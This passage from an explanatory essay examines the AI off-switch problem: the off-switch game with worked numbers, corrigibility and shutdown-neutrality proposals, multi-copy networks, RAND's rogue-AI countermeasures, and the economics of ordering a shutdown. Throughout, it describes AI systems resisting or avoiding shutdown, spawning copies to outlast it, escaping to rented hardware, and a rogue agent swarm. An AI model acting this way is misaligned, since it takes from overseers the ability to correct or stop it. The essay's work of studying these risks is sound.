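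Suppose an action is worth +10 to the machine's operator with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and she knows which but the machine doesn't. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for her decision, she allows the action in the good case and blocks it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore waits, because disabling the switch would make things worse by its own standard.

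In general, the advantage of waiting over the machine's best alternative is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the machine thinks the action could turn out either way. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't make a rational decision worse on average.

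The agent in the earlier calculation gave up 5 to escape a 20% chance of shutdown, because shutdown could only make it worse off. In the off-switch game, shutdown is sometimes the best result for the machine too. But the machine has a reason to wait for her decision only if it treats that decision as evidence about which result is best. If it thought her decision was random, waiting would give it some chance of acting and some chance of being off, which can't be better than choosing the better of the two itself. With a person who presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off.

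### Confident machines and fallible people

The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain, and a person's mistakes can then wipe it out. Keep the values of +10 and −20, and suppose that she makes the wrong choice equally often in both cases:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
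|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 60% confidence, a machine that stopped waiting for the human's decision would switch itself off. In the other rows, it would act without asking her. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason not to ask.

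People would sometimes want a machine not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a machine can be certain and wrong, and it would then disregard an adult's objection as it would a toddler's. A network that keeps learning about people will also tend to become more confident about what they want, so it may become less likely to let them switch it off.

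People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in part of their analysis, so the table somewhat overstates human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine infers a person's values from the preferences she reports. Its uncertainty comes from learning about her, so designers don't have to add it by hand.

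A bigger difficulty with networks is that they may have much more information than the person at the switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side have private information, and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown. Suppose a network that runs a hospital's computers detects failing disks and starts copying patient records elsewhere. The operator sees only a large transfer of private data, so she sensibly tries to stop it. A network that cared about her aims might keep copying, but so would one that was stealing the records, and she couldn't tell which she was dealing with.

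The philosopher Sven Neth gave two more reasons for doubt in 2025. The original argument assumes that the machine maximises expected utility, but agents that treat risk differently may turn down information even when it is free. And even a machine that seeks information may not expect a person's decision to reveal her actual preferences. The first reason matters in practice because nobody knows how to train a large model to follow a particular decision rule reliably.

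### Making an agent neutral about shutdown

Designers could instead try to build an agent that accepts shutdown whatever it believes about people's wishes. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the default incentive rational agents have to resist. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down safely when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the agent to pass this behaviour on to any subsystems it created. No proposal they examined had been shown to meet all these requirements.

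*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the agent must still pursue its objectives effectively while running, which rules out the easy solution of an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. Some existing models have subverted shutdown in tests.

One idea, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, is to compensate the agent for being shut down. If it expects 100 units of utility from finishing its task, it also gets 100 for stopping when someone presses the button. At 99 it would try to prevent the press, and at 101 it would try to cause one. At exactly 100 it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it would cut the button's cable if that saved a little electricity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly describe the best result of this line of work as a machine that is indifferent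 between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 how general the problem is. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, Thornley considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end. Thornley also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with the button, only about the resulting chances. Under these conditions, the agent will prevent shutdown if it expects to do better while running, and cause it if it expects to do better switched off. Many agents plausibly think they can do more good while running, so good intentions don't solve the problem.

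Thornley's proposed solution drops the usual assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent would prefer earning $6 to $5 if it ran for one day, and $60 to $50 if it ran for ten, but it would have no preference between any one-day outcome and any ten-day outcome. This is sturdier than exact indifference, because adding a small bonus to one side doesn't create a preference. The agent would refuse the earlier deal, in which it gives up 5 to remove a 20% chance of shutdown, because it would be 5 worse off if it ran to the end and wouldn't count a better chance of running to the end as a gain. To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same length of run, so it learns to vary the length. They first tried this on small agents moving around simulated grids.

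Nobody yet knows whether preferences like these would last in a network that rewrites itself. Omohundro's argument that such a system would repair its preferences applies less clearly here, because a gap in a ranking is not a contradiction and need not lead to the circular trips between three cities in his example. But a network that filled the gap for some other reason would no longer be neutral about shutdown.

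### Many copies and no single button

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that, at the most extreme, their two players could represent the human race and all AI systems together. But people disagree about what to switch off, and a network with many owners would have to decide whose objection counted. More supervisors can also make things worse. Suppose ten copies each ask a different supervisor about the same action, each supervisor errs 5% of the time, and one approval is enough. If the action is bad, the chance that at least one supervisor approves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. With the original 60% confidence, waiting is then worth about 2.8, compared with 5.3 for a single supervisor who errs just as often. The copies would still ask, but people would get about half the benefit. To prevent this, one supervisor's refusal would have to bind every copy, and the copies would need a reliable way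 to receive it.

Soares and colleagues wanted shutdown behaviour to carry over whenever an agent modified itself or built a new subsystem. This corrigibility requirement becomes the important one for a network, because a network does both constantly, and a patchwork network also uses agents that other companies built. An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to install one in its successor. If each new copy has a 99.9% chance of inheriting the behaviour, about ten copies in a network of 10,000 will not respond to the shutdown signal.

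Thornley's solution depends on what counts as the length of a run. A copy could be entirely neutral about how long it runs and still care whether the task gets done, so it might start another copy shortly before someone switched it off, without resisting its own shutdown. To account for this, designers would have to train each copy to be neutral about how long the whole network runs, from its start until its last copy stops. The copies may have no way to observe when the last one stops.

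Some of these difficulties arise because an off button has to reach every copy. Engineers could instead let each copy run only while it keeps receiving signed permits that each expire after, say, an hour. To stop the network, people would stop issuing permits, and copies that had lost contact would stop too. However, a fault in the permit system would shut down everything that depended on the network. The check also protects people only from copies that leave it in place, so it depends on what a self-modifying system would choose to change.

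### Three last resorts

If the network does not stop, people have to stop it from outside. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, considers the worst case, in which a hostile AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It examines only three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

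One measure is to send other AI programs after it. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the hostile system needed, and "hunter/killer" programs that would find its copies and delete them. Governments could give the hunters whole data centres, while the hostile system might have to rely on machines it had broken into. But a hunter might need so much independence to win that humans could not call it off, and restricting it enough to keep it under control might make it lose. Digital vermin could carry a built-in off switch, but the hostile system might find it and use it. Vermeer thinks these tools look more likely to work than the other two measures, though they are still highly speculative. They would also do less damage to human infrastructure, unless they became a second system that nobody could stop.

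A second measure is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the system could no longer spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it. First, the United States could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but it would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Second, it could target the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the main servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names at all. Third, people could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these, along with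 over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still carry some.

Shutting down the internet would do enormous damage to people, since payments, emergency services, traffic control and much of industry rely on it. A shutdown would also only contain the hostile system. People would still have to remove it from each infected machine, and organise that work without the internet. Any copies they missed could multiply again. If they destroyed 99% of the copies and the rest doubled in number once a day, the system would be back to its original size within a week.

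Vermeer's third measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 of them, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses might still fail to disable the AI, because a windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the field inside it about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better shielded targets. The pulses might do more harm to power lines, which people need at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a workable option, since an AI that survived in shielded machines or backups would then face a crippled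 humanity.

He suggests that the measures might work better in combination, starting with hunter programs, then an internet shutdown, with the nuclear option as a last resort. The hunter programs would go first because an internet shutdown would strand them as well.

This analysis is pessimistic partly because of its scope. Vermeer excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that requires long negotiation with other countries. He also assumed that the system could survive without human maintenance. The paper gives good reason to think that one country couldn't improvise a worldwide shutdown, but it doesn't show that many countries and companies with a rehearsed plan would fail to stop a system that still depended on them. Vermeer calls for that kind of preparation, and concludes that the lack of good remedies makes prevention more important.

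### Plans made before the emergency

Little of this preparation had happened by 2025. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They report that researchers have seen warning signs of autonomous replication in advanced models, and they caution that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They want governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control, track computing power, report incidents and practise their responses.

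Officials would also have to know who or what was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI acting on its own or somebody else. For example, they might want to threaten China if it had launched the attack, but might need its help to switch off machines there if an AI had acted on its own. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. They wanted faster technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan in place before a crisis began.

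### How short the leash is

A system becomes hard to switch off when it no longer depends on anyone who wants to stop it. Being in many places at once is weak evidence that a self-improving global system would have no off switch, although people who make that claim often cite it. As Vox notes, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, but the companies that operate them can still withdraw them from every one. In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's own runs, and the attack faded when many of those runs ended.

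The most capable models need specialised chips, data centres and large power supplies, and people can intervene at each of these points. Only a few companies can make the chips, and a few cloud providers own most of the data centres. Home computers would be a poor substitute. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to hold the weights. That would take more than 60 laptops with 16 gigabytes each, and laptops joined by home internet connections would exchange data far too slowly to run the model well.

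Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, makes a similar argument in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. An ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked devices, costs very little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company that provides it can watch the activity and cut it off. If it uses an open model, which anyone can download, the model's developer can't do this, but somebody still has to pay for the computing.

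Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on technology risks, thinks humans could lose control at that point. In the Gulf News story, he describes a system that contacts a cloud provider and arranges to run on outside hardware. Its developer could no longer turn it off, and whoever was paying for the hardware might not know the system was there. It could then spread by breaking into more machines or getting its own money.

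Money is still a constraint, though a looser one. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, running 1,000 of them all year would cost about $17.5 million, so the system would need a steady income, and its payments would leave records. But a provider that receives $17.5 million a year has little reason to question the customer unless the law requires it. Providers could check who their customers are and what large jobs are for. Nearly all providers would have to do this, because a system refused by one could go to another. Such checks would not cover smaller models that run on a single ordinary computer, so they would become less effective as small models become more capable.

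*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published that September, makes the most alarming forecast. Amodei called the July agents a fanatically devoted collective and argued that a swarm with similar misalignment and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it with a lasting botnet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He did not explain step by step how this could happen. He wanted AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could catch up.

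Several of the security specialists who spoke to Sabin were unconvinced. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it has so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched.

Dhamani's question is a good one because a swarm could do great harm without holding the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security firm, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. So Amodei's figure for the damage is easier to believe than his description of the takeover. Lee's point about computing costs also applies less to a swarm that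 does its damage in a few days than to one that has to pay for computing for years.

### A shutdown nobody orders

A shutdown can be technically possible and still never happen, because it costs too much. Let C be the cost of a shutdown, L the loss if the system causes a disaster, p the probability that it will do so if people leave it running, and r the probability that a shutdown would prevent the disaster. Considering only average costs, officials should order the shutdown if

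prL > C.

Suppose a disaster would cost $50 trillion and shutting down much of the internet would cost $1 trillion. When the first odd reports arrive, a shutdown has a 90% chance of working, so it is worth ordering if the probability of disaster without it is above about 2.2%. Officials estimate that probability at 2% and wait. A month later, much stronger evidence leads them to raise their estimate to 15%. But by then the system has spread and a shutdown has only a 10% chance of working, so the probability would have to be above 20% to justify one. Officials wait again, and the system is never switched off, even though each decision was reasonable on the figures they had.

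Real officials would probably wait longer still, because they would take the blame for the cost of a shutdown and nobody could prove that it had prevented anything. C also rises as society comes to depend more on AI. If hospitals and banks could no longer work without a network, people would keep it running for their own sake, even if it did nothing to prevent a shutdown.

Part of the remedy is to make C smaller. A shutdown would cost less if hospitals and power companies could operate for a week without AI or the internet. Limited shutdowns help even more. If one cloud provider could disconnect a suspicious group of customers for a day at a cost of $5 billion, with the same 90% chance of preventing the disaster, doing so would be worthwhile once the probability of disaster reached about 1 in 9,000. This would work only while the activity was still in one place, and somebody at the provider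 would need the authority to cut off paying customers on a suspicion that would usually turn out to be wrong.
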